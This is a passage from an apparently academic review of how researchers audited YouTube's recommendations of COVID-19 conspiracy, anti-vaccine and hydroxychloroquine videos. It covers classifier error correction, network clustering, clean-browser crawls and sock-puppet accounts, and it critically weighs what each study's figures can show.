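Ng and colleagues also list the videos YouTube recommended most often among those their classifier labelled irrelevant. For the paid American participants, the top three included *Excess deaths, the data* (2022), a 15-minute video by John Campbell, a retired British nurse educator with 2.46 million subscribers. Campbell's description of the video, which doesn't mention vaccines, starts with the Scottish mountain biker Rab Wardell, who had died in his sleep at 37 after a cardiac arrest, and cites research on athletes who die suddenly. He writes that England and Wales had seen around 1,000 extra deaths a week, "none of which are due to covid", and quotes an Oxford professor's call for an investigation.

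Deaths were higher than expected, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found no evidence linking the excess to vaccination. Its article *No evidence the media is covering up vaccine deaths* listed other explanations, including hot weather, an ageing population, illness after COVID-19 infection and treatment missed during lockdowns. Full Fact was responding to a rumour that news stories about heart problems were hiding vaccine deaths. Others blamed vaccines openly, including a fitness instructor whose Facebook video Science Feedback, another fact-checker, reviewed.

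Campbell returned to the subject in January 2023. In Science Feedback's *Studies indicate that COVID-19 vaccination doesn’t increase risk of death*, reviewers noted that he never stated that vaccines had caused the excess deaths. He discussed excess deaths, then deaths by vaccination status, and added that "we're not saying there's a connection". The reviewers found that he had misread European data on children, and that COVID-19 could itself explain some of the deaths, since infection raises the risk of heart disease for months afterwards. By October 2023 he was claiming that countries with higher vaccination rates had more excess deaths. Science Feedback (2023) rated this misleading because he had picked the countries that fitted his claim.

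These reviews concern other videos, so they cannot establish what Campbell implied in this one. Judging by the video's description alone, "irrelevant" is a defensible label, because Ng and colleagues define the category as videos unrelated to vaccination. But their anti-vaccine category includes videos meant to "inspire skepticism about the safety of vaccination", and many viewers who knew the rumour about heart deaths could have taken this one that way. A classifier trained mostly on words is poorly suited to detecting such a hint.

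The label given to one popular video can change the result. The American participants' lists held 7,422 recommendations, so every 74 appearances of Campbell's video would move the anti-vaccine share by one percentage point. The video cites a news report of 24 August 2022, and the team recruited these participants in February and August 2022. Only those who took part in the last week or so could have seen it, yet it was among the most frequent recommendations in its category. Even if it were labelled anti-vaccine, it would not count as a conspiracy video unless Campbell alleged a plot. Auditors can report their results with such videos counted both ways, and Jung and colleagues did this kind of check for their videos about the virus's origin.

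### Correcting for classifier error

Mistakes matter most when the category is rare, because a small error rate among the many ordinary videos can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. Let *p* be the true share of anti-vaccine videos, *s* the classifier's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of all other videos that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is

*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

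and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Ng and colleagues reported that the average share of anti-vaccine videos stayed well below 6% at every step. The table shows what the true share would be under different false-positive rates, assuming an observed share of 6% and a recall of 0.79.

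| Assumed false-positive rate | True share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6% |
| 2% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 6% | 0% |

Among 1,000 recommendations, about 14 would be anti-vaccine videos, and the classifier would catch 11 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would also flag 49 of the other 986, so about four in five flagged videos would be false alarms.

Nobody knows which row is right. On the labelled videos, the classifier's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 12%. The rate on the recommendations must have been lower, or the classifier would have flagged around 12% of them even if none were anti-vaccine. A lower rate makes sense because most of the recommendations had nothing to do with vaccines, and the classifier is less likely to mislabel a music video as anti-vaccine than a debate about vaccination. The rate probably also differed between groups, because real viewers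 got more videos about vaccines than the clean browser did, so each group would need its own correction.

Ng and colleagues could have measured the rate by watching a sample of the flagged videos, but they do not report doing so. This check takes little work when a category is rare, because only about 60 of every 1,000 videos are flagged. Finding the missed videos takes more work, because in the example with a 5% rate, three anti-vaccine videos would be among the 940 that the classifier did not flag.

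Faddoul and colleagues instead weighted each flagged video by its probability of being a conspiracy video. Their classifier gives every video a score between 0 and 1, and when one person checked 340 videos, the scores were close to the true rates. For example, about 70% of videos that scored 0.7 were conspiracy videos, so ten recommendations with that score count as seven. They ignored every video with a score of 0.5 or less, which makes their totals conservative. The method depends on the scores staying accurate, and they could become less accurate for a new kind of conspiracy theory. The team had trained the classifier largely on older theories, about subjects such as aliens, the Illuminati and the moon landing.

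### Labelling with language models

A large language model can apply a codebook written in ordinary English without first being trained on thousands of labelled examples. Jung and colleagues compared this approach with conventional classifiers. They assembled 3,075 labelled videos, partly by hiring three workers to label each of 1,988 videos. After training and screening, the workers' agreement reached a kappa of 0.62, which suggests that the low agreement in the pseudoscience audit was not inevitable.

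With five categories, their classifiers reached an accuracy of at most 0.71. They then merged the neutral, irrelevant and virus-origin videos into one category and kept those supporting and opposing misinformation separate. DeBERTa, a language model they had trained on their own labels, then scored highest, at 0.85. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2023, scored 0.79, about the same as a much older method that relies mainly on word counts (0.78). Some of the improvement from 0.71 came from the merger, since confusing a neutral video with an irrelevant one no longer counted as an error.

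Language models are now much more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, so its 0.79 is a poor guide to how well they could do. Cost also matters less if a program first sorts the videos by difficulty. *MythTriage*, the 2025 study of opioid myths, used a small model for easy videos and a large language model for the harder ones.

Better models would make it practical to relabel the lists of videos that researchers saved in 2020, provided they also saved the titles and transcripts. A team could apply the conspiracy, misinformation and anti-vaccine definitions to the same videos and report three comparable percentages. Someone would still have to decide whether opposition to mandates counts as anti-vaccine. Agreement between several runs of one model is weak evidence of accuracy, because the runs can share the same mistake, such as always taking Campbell's hints literally. The team would also have to compare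 the model's labels with those of people who have watched the videos.

### Finding clusters

Labels describe videos one at a time, but critics accuse YouTube of linking conspiracy videos together, so auditors also look for clusters, which are groups of videos with more links among themselves than chance would produce. Auditors also cluster channels. Faddoul and colleagues started from 250 popular English-language channels and repeatedly added the channel YouTube recommended most often until they had 12,000. They then used a clustering program to pick out 1,103 news and information channels, and added by hand 43 that it had missed.

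The standard score for a division into clusters is modularity:

*Q* = Σ [ *L* / *m* − (*d* / 2*m*)² ]

The sum runs over all the clusters. *L* is the number of links inside a cluster, *m* is the number of links in the whole network, and *d* is the number of link ends attached to the cluster's videos. *L* / *m* is the share of all links that lie inside the cluster, and the squared term is the share expected if the same link ends were paired at random. This version ignores the direction of recommendations. The directed version replaces the squared term with the share of all recommendations that start in the cluster multiplied by the share that end in it.

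Suppose six videos form two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F, with one more link between C and D. Each triangle contains three of the seven links and seven of the 14 link ends (three at the video with the extra link and two at each of the others). Treating each triangle as a cluster gives *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Putting all six videos in one cluster gives 0.

Trying every possible division would take far too long for thousands of videos, so Faddoul and colleagues used the Louvain method, which searches for a good one step by step. Every video starts as its own cluster, which gives the six videos a modularity of −0.17. The program then moves one video at a time to whichever neighbouring cluster raises modularity most. Joining A to B adds 0.10. C could then join A and B, which adds 0.16, or D, which adds 0.05, so it joins A and B. D, E and F end up together in the same way. When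 no single move raises modularity, the program shrinks each cluster to one point, keeps the links between them and repeats the process. Merging the two triangles would lower modularity from 0.36 to 0, so the program stops.

The clusters depend on how much of the graph the auditor collected. If the same two triangles were part of a network with 25 or more links, merging them would raise modularity, even if they had no links to the rest of the network. In a crawl with thousands of links, a small group of 5G videos could therefore be merged into a larger cluster of news or health videos. The Louvain method can also produce different clusters if it visits the videos in a different order, so auditors should check that their clusters reappear in several runs.

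### Staying in a cluster and getting into it

In the long run, someone who clicks at random through the two triangles stays in the same triangle on six of every seven steps. Two independent walkers would be in the same triangle half the time. Modularity is the difference between these two rates, about 0.36 here. A high score means that walks tend to stay inside their current cluster, but it doesn't measure how many viewers enter a particular cluster.

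A hypothetical graph has 1,000 videos, each with ten recommendations. Twenty are conspiracy videos, and 160 of their 200 recommendations lead to other conspiracy videos. The table compares the case where five recommendations from the other 980 videos lead into this cluster with the case where 500 do.

| | 5 recommendations lead in | 500 lead in |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster's contribution to modularity | 0.0157 | 0.0147 |
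| Chance of entering at each hop from outside | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 20 |
| Long-run share of a random walk spent in the cluster | about 0.25% | about 20% |

The two clusters have almost the same modularity, but a random walker would spend about 80 times as long in the second. To claim that YouTube led people from ordinary videos to conspiracy theories, an auditor has to count the recommendations that lead into the conspiracy cluster.

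The algorithm may not be the only cause of a cluster. YouTube tends to link videos that share an audience, so the viewing habits of people who believe the 5G theory may have produced the cluster, which the algorithm then makes visible to newcomers. Tennis videos probably form a cluster for the same reason. The evidence against the algorithm would be stronger if conspiracy videos clustered more tightly than videos on other subjects with equally devoted audiences, or if a cluster loosened when YouTube changed its software and the audience stayed the same.

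Auditors can also create a misleading cluster through their own labels. If they judge a cluster by its best-known videos and label every video in it as conspiracy, they will mislabel any news reports and debunking videos that YouTube placed nearby. They will then find that conspiracy videos mostly lead to other conspiracy videos, but their labelling method guaranteed that result. To test whether conspiracy videos really lead to each other, they have to label each video from its content, without using its links.

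## Crawls that followed recommendations without a viewing history

Researchers who crawled YouTube with a clean browser or the related-videos API recorded what it recommended to users with no viewing history. They found fewer conspiracy videos recommended beside news videos in early 2020 than in late 2018, and mostly mainstream news channels recommended beside coronavirus videos in spring 2020. None of them measured what share of those spring recommendations led to COVID-19 conspiracy theories, which would be the best test of whether YouTube promoted them in the months that matter most.

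### Conspiracy videos beside the news, 2018 to 2020

Faddoul and colleagues produced the longest series, recording recommendations one hop from more than 1,000 news and information channels every day. They calculated the share that led to conspiracy videos in two ways. The raw share counts every recommendation equally, while the weighted share gives more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, because more people see them. For example, if a video with 900,000 views has no conspiracy videos among its 20 recommendations and a video with 100,000 views has two among its 20, the raw share is 5% (2 of 40) and the weighted share is 1%.

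In late 2018 the raw share reached almost 10% and the weighted share 6%. YouTube announced its demotion of borderline content on 25 January 2019. The team recorded a steady decline from April, and at the start of June the raw share briefly touched 3%, about 70% below its peak. That drop matches the cut in viewing time that YouTube later claimed. The weighted share reached its low in May and then climbed, and by February 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement. The gap between the two shares had narrowed, so the remaining conspiracy recommendations increasingly appeared beside popular videos.

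The timing alone doesn't prove that the demotion caused the fall, since the team had no comparison group of videos that YouTube left alone. The evidence about individual channels is stronger. Before April 2019, ten channels accounted for more than 20% of all conspiracy recommendations, and afterwards they accounted for less than 0.5%. A drop that sharp is hard to explain unless YouTube had largely stopped recommending them. Meanwhile the combined share of five other channels (Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool) rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed conspiracy videos with ordinary ones.

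David Icke's own channel was among the ten that nearly disappeared, but London Real, one of the five that rose, streamed an interview with him in April 2020. Demoting a channel does little to limit its owner's appearances on other people's shows.

Faddoul and colleagues suggested three possible reasons for the rebound. Creators may have learned to avoid detection, YouTube may have tried to automate manual work, or it may have relaxed its criteria because viewers were less engaged or unhappy. Outsiders couldn't test any of these explanations.

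The team also found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos more often after other conspiracy videos than after ordinary ones. This tendency was strongest from October 2018 to January 2019, then weakened roughly in proportion to the overall share of conspiracy recommendations. Someone watching a conspiracy video in 2020 would therefore have been recommended fewer of them than in 2018, but the ratio between that viewer's number and an ordinary news viewer's had changed little.

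The crawl found no recommendations of coronavirus conspiracy videos, although many were already on the site. YouTube also rarely recommended videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or the attacks of 11 September 2001, the three subjects it had named in its announcement. It recommended other conspiracy subjects more often. Political theories such as QAnon, whose followers believe in secret revelations from a US government insider, made up about 26% of the conspiracy videos the team found and 13% of the conspiracy recommendations. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that YouTube could suppress a topic when it chose to.

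The finding of no coronavirus conspiracy videos is limited evidence because it covers only the weeks up to February 2020, before the Icke interview and "Plandemic". The team had trained its classifier on older theories, so it may have missed some new ones, and it kept only each day's 1,000 most recommended videos. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that YouTube was widely recommending coronavirus conspiracy videos beside popular news channels when the outbreak began.

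### What an anti-vaccine video led to

The four vaccine networks that Tang and colleagues built in November 2019 are the closest thing to a baseline for people who reached a conspiracy video through a link on another site rather than a search. The networks that started from anti-vaccine videos contained far more anti-vaccine material than those that started from searches.

The starting point also affected whose videos appeared. In the two search networks, government agencies, universities and hospitals posted about 70% of the vaccine videos. In the two networks that started from anti-vaccine videos, they posted 13% and 3%, and ordinary users posted 47% and 65%. The networks also differed on other health subjects. In the search networks, 1% to 2% of the health videos contained misinformation, compared with 41% and 46% in the other two. A viewer who came for vaccine conspiracy theories would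 therefore also have found false claims about diets and cancer cures nearby.

Tang and colleagues then examined which videos had a link to an anti-vaccine video. They reported the results as odds ratios, which can be used to calculate the counts in the table.

| Network and type of video | Videos | Linked to an anti-vaccine video |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy seeds: anti-vaccine | 36 | 27 (75%) |
| Conspiracy seeds: pro-vaccine | 34 | 24 (71%) |
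| Conspiracy seeds: not about vaccines | 413 | 68 (16%) |
| "Expert" seeds: anti-vaccine | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| "Expert" seeds: pro-vaccine | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| "Expert" seeds: not about vaccines | 511 | 56 (11%) |

The team concluded that people who watch a pro-vaccine video are relatively likely to be offered an anti-vaccine one. The table can't support this, because the team built undirected networks, in which a recommendation from one video to another counts as a link for both. If YouTube suggested a pro-vaccine video beside an anti-vaccine seed, the pro-vaccine video counts as linked to anti-vaccine material, even if none of its own recommendations led to anti-vaccine videos. Many of the pro-vaccine videos probably entered the crawl this way. The 71% could partly reflect YouTube offering reliable information to people who were watching anti-vaccine videos.

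The result for anti-vaccine videos doesn't have this problem, since any link between two of them leads from one anti-vaccine video to another. It therefore supports the narrower conclusion that shortly before the pandemic, YouTube still recommended anti-vaccine videos to people who were already watching one.

### January to March 2020: a network of comments

Few researchers have studied YouTube during the pandemic's first weeks. *The Networked Context of COVID-19 Misinformation* (2021) covers January to March 2020 and draws on 10,724 videos and about 2.6 million comments, collected with the keyword "corona". Its networks link videos, comments and replies. Each link exists because a person wrote something, whether or not YouTube had recommended the video, so the study is not an audit of recommendations.

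The paper forms part of a doctoral thesis by Röchert (2022), *Investigating Political and Informational Homogeneity in Social Media Using Computational Methods*, which explains how the team measured whether misinformation was isolated. They labelled each video and comment as misinformation or not and calculated the E-I index:

*E-I* = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

*E* is the number of links to the other category and *I* the number of links within the same one. The index is −1 if misinformation links only to misinformation and +1 if it links only to other content. For misinformation, it was 0.79 in January and 0.84 in February and March, so about nine in ten links went to other content. People who spread false claims about the virus were mostly talking to people who did not, and perhaps arguing with them.

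A high score is partly due to misinformation being rare. If one item in ten is misinformation and people reply at random, nine in ten of its links will go to other content, giving a score of 0.8. The team therefore also ran permutation tests, which shuffle the labels to show what scores chance alone would produce. The index can detect isolated groups. In another of the thesis's studies, commenters who believed that the earth is hollow scored −0.79, meaning that most of their links were to people who agreed with them.

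These results help show whether believers in coronavirus misinformation had withdrawn into their own discussions, but not whether YouTube led anyone to the videos, because most people who watch a recommended video never comment on it. Röchert crawled recommendations for another study in the thesis, on German politics and right-wing populism, but none of the seed videos concerned COVID-19. After a right-wing populist video, the next recommendation was another one 54% of the time, falling to about 38% one hop later. Politically neutral videos led to right-wing populist ones only about 2% of the time.

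### "Up next" after a coronavirus search

The Australian crawl by Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues was the first of these to record recommendations beside coronavirus videos. It started from the newest "coronavirus" videos and followed recommendations for three hops. It ran from 7 March to 22 April 2020, a period that included the Icke interview and YouTube's ban on videos blaming the disease on 5G. It ended when YouTube changed its API and the team could no longer search for newly uploaded videos.

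YouTube mostly recommended large news channels, and kept returning to the same ones. At the first hop, 49% of the channels in the team's analysis reappeared on more than one day, compared with 6% of the individual videos. NBC News ranked first at every hop, and between 70% and 75% of the top 20 channels were American, although the team used an Australian internet address. In practice, YouTube's preference for authoritative sources favoured broadcasters over health agencies, and the channels of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not appear at any of the three hops.

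Fox News, which other researchers had linked to COVID-19 misinformation, rose from 17th place at the first hop to 10th at the second and 7th at the third. It had a tenth as many recommendations as NBC News at the first hop and a fifth as many at the third. But the team counted the channel's recommendations without labelling the videos, so the rise might have come entirely from recommendations of accurate reports.

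The team identified one clearly questionable video near the top of the list, an interview with Judy Mikovits by New Tang Dynasty, a channel connected to the Epoch Media Group. Mikovits, a discredited scientist who later appeared in "Plandemic", raised doubts about the origin of the virus. YouTube recommended the interview 12 times over two days at the first hop, making it the sixth most recommended video there. Because it could appear only once beside each starting video, it was among the first five suggestions for 12 of the 40 videos the team started from on those days. Someone who watched a new coronavirus video on one of those days had a good chance of seeing it. Over the whole period, its 12 appearances were a tiny fraction of the 4,700 places available at the first hop.

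The same researchers ran a parallel crawl from the word "feminism", where the third most recommended video at the first hop was a 2015 lecture on the dangers of mobile phone radiation. They suggested that public discussion of the 5G theory might explain why it had resurfaced. The lecture predates COVID-19, but a viewer worried about phone masts could easily take it as support for the theory. It had no obvious connection with the search, so it may be an example of the algorithm recommending videos about a current public concern to people watching something unrelated.

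The crawl could collect up to 145,700 coronavirus recommendations, but the team looked closely only at the 20 most recommended channels and the few most recommended videos at each hop. If 1% of those recommendations, about 1,460, had led to conspiracy videos, they could all have gone unnoticed as long as YouTube spread them over enough different videos. The crawl is good evidence that no 5G video dominated the recommendations, but poor evidence of how many 5G videos YouTube recommended less often.

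### False claims from mainstream channels

A crawl of Brazilian videos tested a case where YouTube's assumption that established news organisations are safer to recommend often failed. By March 2021, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, had spent a year promoting hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine as treatments for COVID-19. On 16 March, researchers searched the API for both names in Portuguese. They took 500 seed videos, collected up to 50 related videos for each and followed the links for one hop. From the resulting 11,779 videos, they kept the 751 with one of the drugs in the title.

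Three people then watched all 751 videos. They labelled 323 (43%) as favouring the drugs, 368 (49%) as opposing them and 60 (8%) as having no clear position. Mainstream media had posted 72% of the favourable videos, many of which were clips of television programmes or of Bolsonaro speaking without correction.

The API listed favourable videos more often than opposing ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.35, apparently in standard deviations. Favourable videos also tended to lead to other favourable videos, while opposing videos more often led outside their group. Across the whole network, videos clustered mildly by position. The E-I index was −0.02, so about 51% of links joined videos with the same position, compared with about 43% if links were random among groups of these sizes (0.43² + 0.49² + 0.08²).

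The researchers concluded that YouTube's algorithm had fuelled the spread of misinformation about the drugs. But their figures are also consistent with the algorithm mostly responding to viewers' behaviour. Favourable videos received more views, likes and comments, and on each of four channels that had posted both kinds, the favourable ones got significantly more likes. YouTube's ranking uses signals like these, so it might have recommended the videos more often because people liked them. The correlation between views and recommendations was weak, at 0.29, so view counts explain only about 8% of the variation in recommendations. But views, likes and recommendations each increase the others, and a crawl from a single day can't separate their effects.

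Large channels also carried doubtful material in the pre-pandemic data. Two of the five channels that gained from the 2019 demotion, Fox News and Science Channel, were established television brands. A system that judges videos by their channel will miss false claims made on trusted channels, and in Brazil those claims often came from the head of state, whose speeches were news whether or not they were true. The Brazilian crawl is therefore strong evidence of a gap in YouTube's approach to misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about conspiracy theories, because a video could count as favouring the drugs without alleging any plot.

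YouTube announced in April 2021 that it had removed videos about unproven COVID-19 drugs, but in August about 90% of the favourable videos in the sample were still online. The rest, taken down by YouTube or their owners, had already received over four million views by March.

### Conspiracy topics compared with others

Conspiracy videos may cluster only because videos on every topic with a devoted audience do. In *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing 40 topics, which they sorted into news, science, conspiracy and non-controversial subjects. They collected 15,455 videos and 154,311 recommendations, about ten per video. They reasoned that if the algorithm created rabbit holes, conspiracy videos should form more modular and less centralised networks than videos on other topics, with more links between videos on the same topic.

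The conspiracy networks were small, sparse and centralised, which contradicts two of those three expectations. In a centralised network, many recommendations lead to a few prominent videos, so a viewer who keeps clicking is likely to come back to the same ones. A video's view count predicted how often YouTube recommended it, but its positive or negative tone did not. This weakens the idea that the algorithm rewards angry or frightening videos for their tone, though such videos might still benefit indirectly if they attract more views.

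The design is better than one that looks only at conspiracy videos, because it compares them with videos on other topics. But demoting conspiracy videos can also produce a sparse network, since YouTube withholds links that a shared audience would otherwise create. The result would therefore fit a recommender that YouTube had already corrected as well as one that never promoted conspiracy videos. It is indirect evidence about the pandemic, because it compares broad topics and doesn't trace what YouTube suggested beside coronavirus news in 2020.

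### Month, language and label

Researchers using the same method can get very different results a few months apart. Faddoul and colleagues would have reported a raw share of almost 10% if they had crawled only in late 2018, and 3% if they had crawled only at the start of June 2019. The Mikovits interview took up about 6% of the first-hop places on two days in spring 2020 and was not prominent on the others. A one-day crawl, like the Brazilian one, could fall on either kind of day, and the researchers could not tell which.

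Language may also matter. The researchers who studied Brazil suspected that YouTube had put more work into its recommendations in English than in Portuguese, which is plausible because it began the demotion in the United States. But their crawl also differed from the English-language ones in date, subject and method. Isolating the effect of language would have required running the same search in English and Portuguese on the same day and labeling both sets of results the same way.

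Labelling criteria change the results as much as dates do. The Oxford Internet Institute's *COVID-19 Misinformation Newsletter 15 February 2022* (2022) summarised a content analysis by Nahema Marchal and Hubert Au, in which fewer than 2% of the COVID-19 videos made unsubstantiated claims about the virus's origins, transmission or cure. The Brazilian researchers' figure of 43% is more than 20 times as high, but they searched for two disputed drugs and counted every video that favoured the drugs, even if it made no false statement.

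Some researchers calculate shares out of the videos on the topic, and others out of all the videos they collected. The table gives both shares for the vaccine and hydroxychloroquine crawls.

| Crawl | Share of videos on the topic | Share of all videos collected |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine, from pro-vaccine searches | 7% | 1.1% |
| Anti-vaccine, from anti-vaccine searches | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Anti-vaccine, from conspiracy seeds | 51% | 7.5% |
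| Anti-vaccine, from "expert" seeds | 63% | 4.5% |
| Favouring hydroxychloroquine, Brazil | 43% | 2.7% |

The "expert" seeds led to the most anti-vaccine material by the first column, but the conspiracy seeds did by the second. The first column shows what YouTube offered people who stayed on the topic, while the second is closer to what a person clicking at random would see. Neither can be compared directly with the 3% to 10% reported by Faddoul and colleagues, who counted a video each time YouTube recommended it, whereas the table counts each video once. The 2.7% is a minimum because it leaves out videos that favoured the drugs without naming either in the title.

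### Why a count of studies doesn't measure an effect

For *Systematic review*, Muhsin Yesilada and Stephan Lewandowsky searched research databases in November and December 2020. They screened 1,187 studies and kept 23. Of these, 14 implicated YouTube's recommender in leading people to problematic content, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it.

The reviewers did not calculate an average effect, because the studies' designs and measures differed too much. They also treated all the studies as equal in quality. The count of 14 to two doesn't measure the size of any effect, and a crawl that found one path to a conspiracy video could count as much as a study that measured millions of recommendations. A full crawl can reach conspiracy videos that hardly any random walks would reach, and a reviewer could reasonably record that as evidence of a pathway.

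The reviewers defined a pathway broadly, to include recommendations to problematic videos from both harmless videos and other problematic ones. Only recommendations from harmless videos support the charge that YouTube steered ordinary viewers towards conspiracy theories, because those between problematic videos could equally come from a system that gives people more of what they have already chosen. Faddoul and colleagues found that conspiracy recommendations fell by 70% and later rebounded, and that recommendations continued to link conspiracy videos to one another. The reviewers fairly classed this result as mixed, but that description leaves out the size of the fall and the rebound.

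The studies also measured different things at different times. They appeared between 2013 and 2021, while YouTube was repeatedly changing its algorithm, so findings from 2013 and 2020 may describe different systems. Nine of the 23 concerned extremist or radicalising content and four concerned videos unsuitable for children. Only three were mainly about conspiracy theories and two about vaccines. The review includes little research on the pandemic because its search ended in December 2020. One exception is the pseudoscience audit by Papadamou and colleagues, which covered COVID-19 among other subjects and which the reviewers also classed as mixed.

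Counting the studies that found an increase doesn't show the size of the overall effect. Suppose that 14 teams each study a small topic and find that 1.1% of recommendations lead to conspiracy videos, against a baseline of 1%. Two other teams study the most watched topics and find 3% against a baseline of 10%. The count is 14 to two against YouTube, although the algorithm adds one conspiracy video per 1,000 recommendations in the small topics and removes 70 per 1,000 in the large ones. If the effects were reversed, a count of 14 to two in YouTube's favor could hide a much greater harm. A reviewer would need each study's baseline and the number of people who watch each topic to estimate the overall effect, and most crawls provide neither.

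Only four of the 23 studies allowed for personalisation by building accounts with search and watch histories, so even a well-calculated average would mainly have described people with no history on YouTube and left out most real viewers.

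## Simulated viewers with a watch history

Crawls without a viewing history cannot show how YouTube responds once it learns that someone likes conspiracy videos. Researchers therefore build simulated viewers, also called sock puppets, which are automated accounts or browsers that watch chosen videos to acquire a history. Papadamou and colleagues ran the main study of this kind during the pandemic. YouTube showed more pseudoscience to their account with a history of watching it than to their account with a history of watching science videos. On COVID-19, however, the difference was small (2.1% against 0.8% of the videos each account reached) and may have been due to chance.

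### Three accounts and a threshold of 22 videos

Papadamou and colleagues gave one account a history of popular science videos, another a history of popular pseudoscience videos and a third a mixture of both. They took the 100 videos for each history from their labelled collection, which covered COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat earth. The accounts watched half of each video, since outsiders don't know how watch time affects YouTube's estimate of a viewer's satisfaction. For comparison, the team collected results with a clean browser and the API.

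The researchers settled on a watch history of 100 videos after testing how many YouTube needs before it adapts to a viewer. Using a new account, they played a COVID-19 pseudoscience video, then opened a fixed reference video and recorded the first ten suggestions beside it. They repeated this with new pseudoscience videos until all ten suggestions had already appeared on earlier visits, which happened after 22 videos. They concluded that YouTube needs at least 22 videos before it personalises substantially.

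The test doesn't establish this, because it would end eventually even if YouTube ignored the history. The pool of earlier suggestions grows with every visit, and Roth and colleagues had found that a video has a stable core of only 20 to 30 suggestions. If YouTube picked ten suggestions at random from a fixed pool of 25 each time, the test would usually end within six videos. Real lists also contain rarer suggestions, which would make the test last longer. An identical account that watched nothing between visits would have shown how much of the effect came from the history. The uncertainty matters little for the main experiments, because the team used far more than 22 videos.

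### What the accounts found in December 2020

The team loaded each account's home page 50 times and labelled the top 30 videos. It ran each search 50 times and labelled the top 20 results. For recommendations, it ran its 50 five-hop random walks per search term, leaving out the video that started each one. The table shows the share of distinct videos in each experiment that were pseudoscience.

| | Science account | Pseudoscience account | Mixed account | Clean browser | API |
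|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | 2.4% | 9.8% | 4.4% | 1.9% | n/a |
| Search: COVID-19 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Search: anti-vaccination | 10.0% | 18.0% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 13.4% |
| Search: anti-mask | 4.8% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Search: flat earth | 15.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Walks: COVID-19 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Walks: anti-vaccination | 2.1% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
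| Walks: anti-mask | 0% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Walks: flat earth | 3.1% | 7.1% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the science account's figures are 1.9% for the anti-vaccination walks and 18% for the flat earth searches.)

Watch history had its clearest effect on the home page. The pseudoscience account's share of pseudoscientific videos there was 9.8%, about five times the clean browser's and four times the science account's, and both differences were statistically significant. YouTube has no current video or search query to go on when it fills the home page, so it has to rely more on what it knows about the viewer. But this experiment wasn't limited to a topic, so we can't tell from the 9.8% how many of the videos were about COVID-19.

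The differences in search results are much weaker evidence. The anti-mask percentages fit lists of 20 to 22 different videos, in which 4.8% is one video out of 21 and 9.5% is two. The flat earth figures of 15% and 20% look like three and four videos out of 20. The gap was wider on vaccines, but the clean browser's 15% fell between the two accounts' figures. The science history apparently lowered the share by five points, and the pseudoscience history raised it by only three.

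Of the three accounts, the pseudoscience account had the highest share in its recommendations on every topic. For COVID-19, its share was 2.1%, compared with 0.7% for both the mixed account and the clean browser. The API, which has no watch history, had a higher share on masks (4.6%) than any account, but the team found no statistically significant difference between the API and the clean browser.

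### How much the COVID-19 gap can bear

Papadamou and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference between the science and pseudoscience accounts in the walks on vaccines, masks and the flat earth, but reported none for COVID-19. With two search terms, each account's walks could reach at most 500 suggested videos on the subject, so 2.1% is about ten videos and 0.8% about four. Two accounts that YouTube treated identically would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five. By the same rough calculation, the gap on vaccines wouldn't be significant either, so the team may have based its tests on different counts.

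The team repeated the walks in April and May 2021. The pseudoscience account again received more pseudoscience than the other two on all four topics. The flat earth share fell slightly for every account, and the other changes since December were negligible. If the accounts did not really differ on COVID-19, the pseudoscience account would still rank first both times by chance about one time in nine. A small real difference is therefore more likely than the December figures alone suggest, but the evidence is still weak.

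To check for pseudoscience videos that the classifier had missed, the team reviewed a random 10% of the videos it had labeled "other" and found that 98% of the labels were correct. That is better than the worst case that the classifier's published scores allow, but the 2% error rate is as large as most of the pseudoscience shares in the walks. If all of those errors were pseudoscience videos and affected every account equally, the COVID-19 shares would rise to about 2.8% for the science account and 4.1% for the pseudoscience account, and the ratio between them would fall from about 2.6 to 1.5.

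The low COVID-19 figures may reflect the choice of search terms. Papadamou and colleagues used the neutral terms "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" for this topic, whereas for the others they used "anti-vaccination", "anti-vaxx", "anti-mask" and "flat earth", which name the false belief or the movement behind it. They took the lower COVID-19 figures as a sign that YouTube had acted against COVID-19 misinformation with some success. But masks were a pandemic subject too, and the figure for "anti-mask" searches in a clean browser was 9.1%. They suggested that YouTube had had less time to deal with masks, but the difference in wording could also explain the result.

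The team did not try loaded searches such as "coronavirus 5G" or "vaccine microchip", so the low COVID-19 figures describe what ordinary searchers were offered.

### Loaded searches in German

*Algorithmic content selection in Switzerland* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2023) reports a study funded by Switzerland's federal communications office. On three days in May and June 2022, 48 simulated viewers entered 14 German queries about the pandemic into YouTube. Half were neutral, such as "corona-impfung" (corona vaccination), and half suggested an interest in misinformation, such as "corona-impfung mikrochip", "5g corona" and "corona-lüge" (corona lie). Trained students then labelled the first three minutes of every video in the top ten results.

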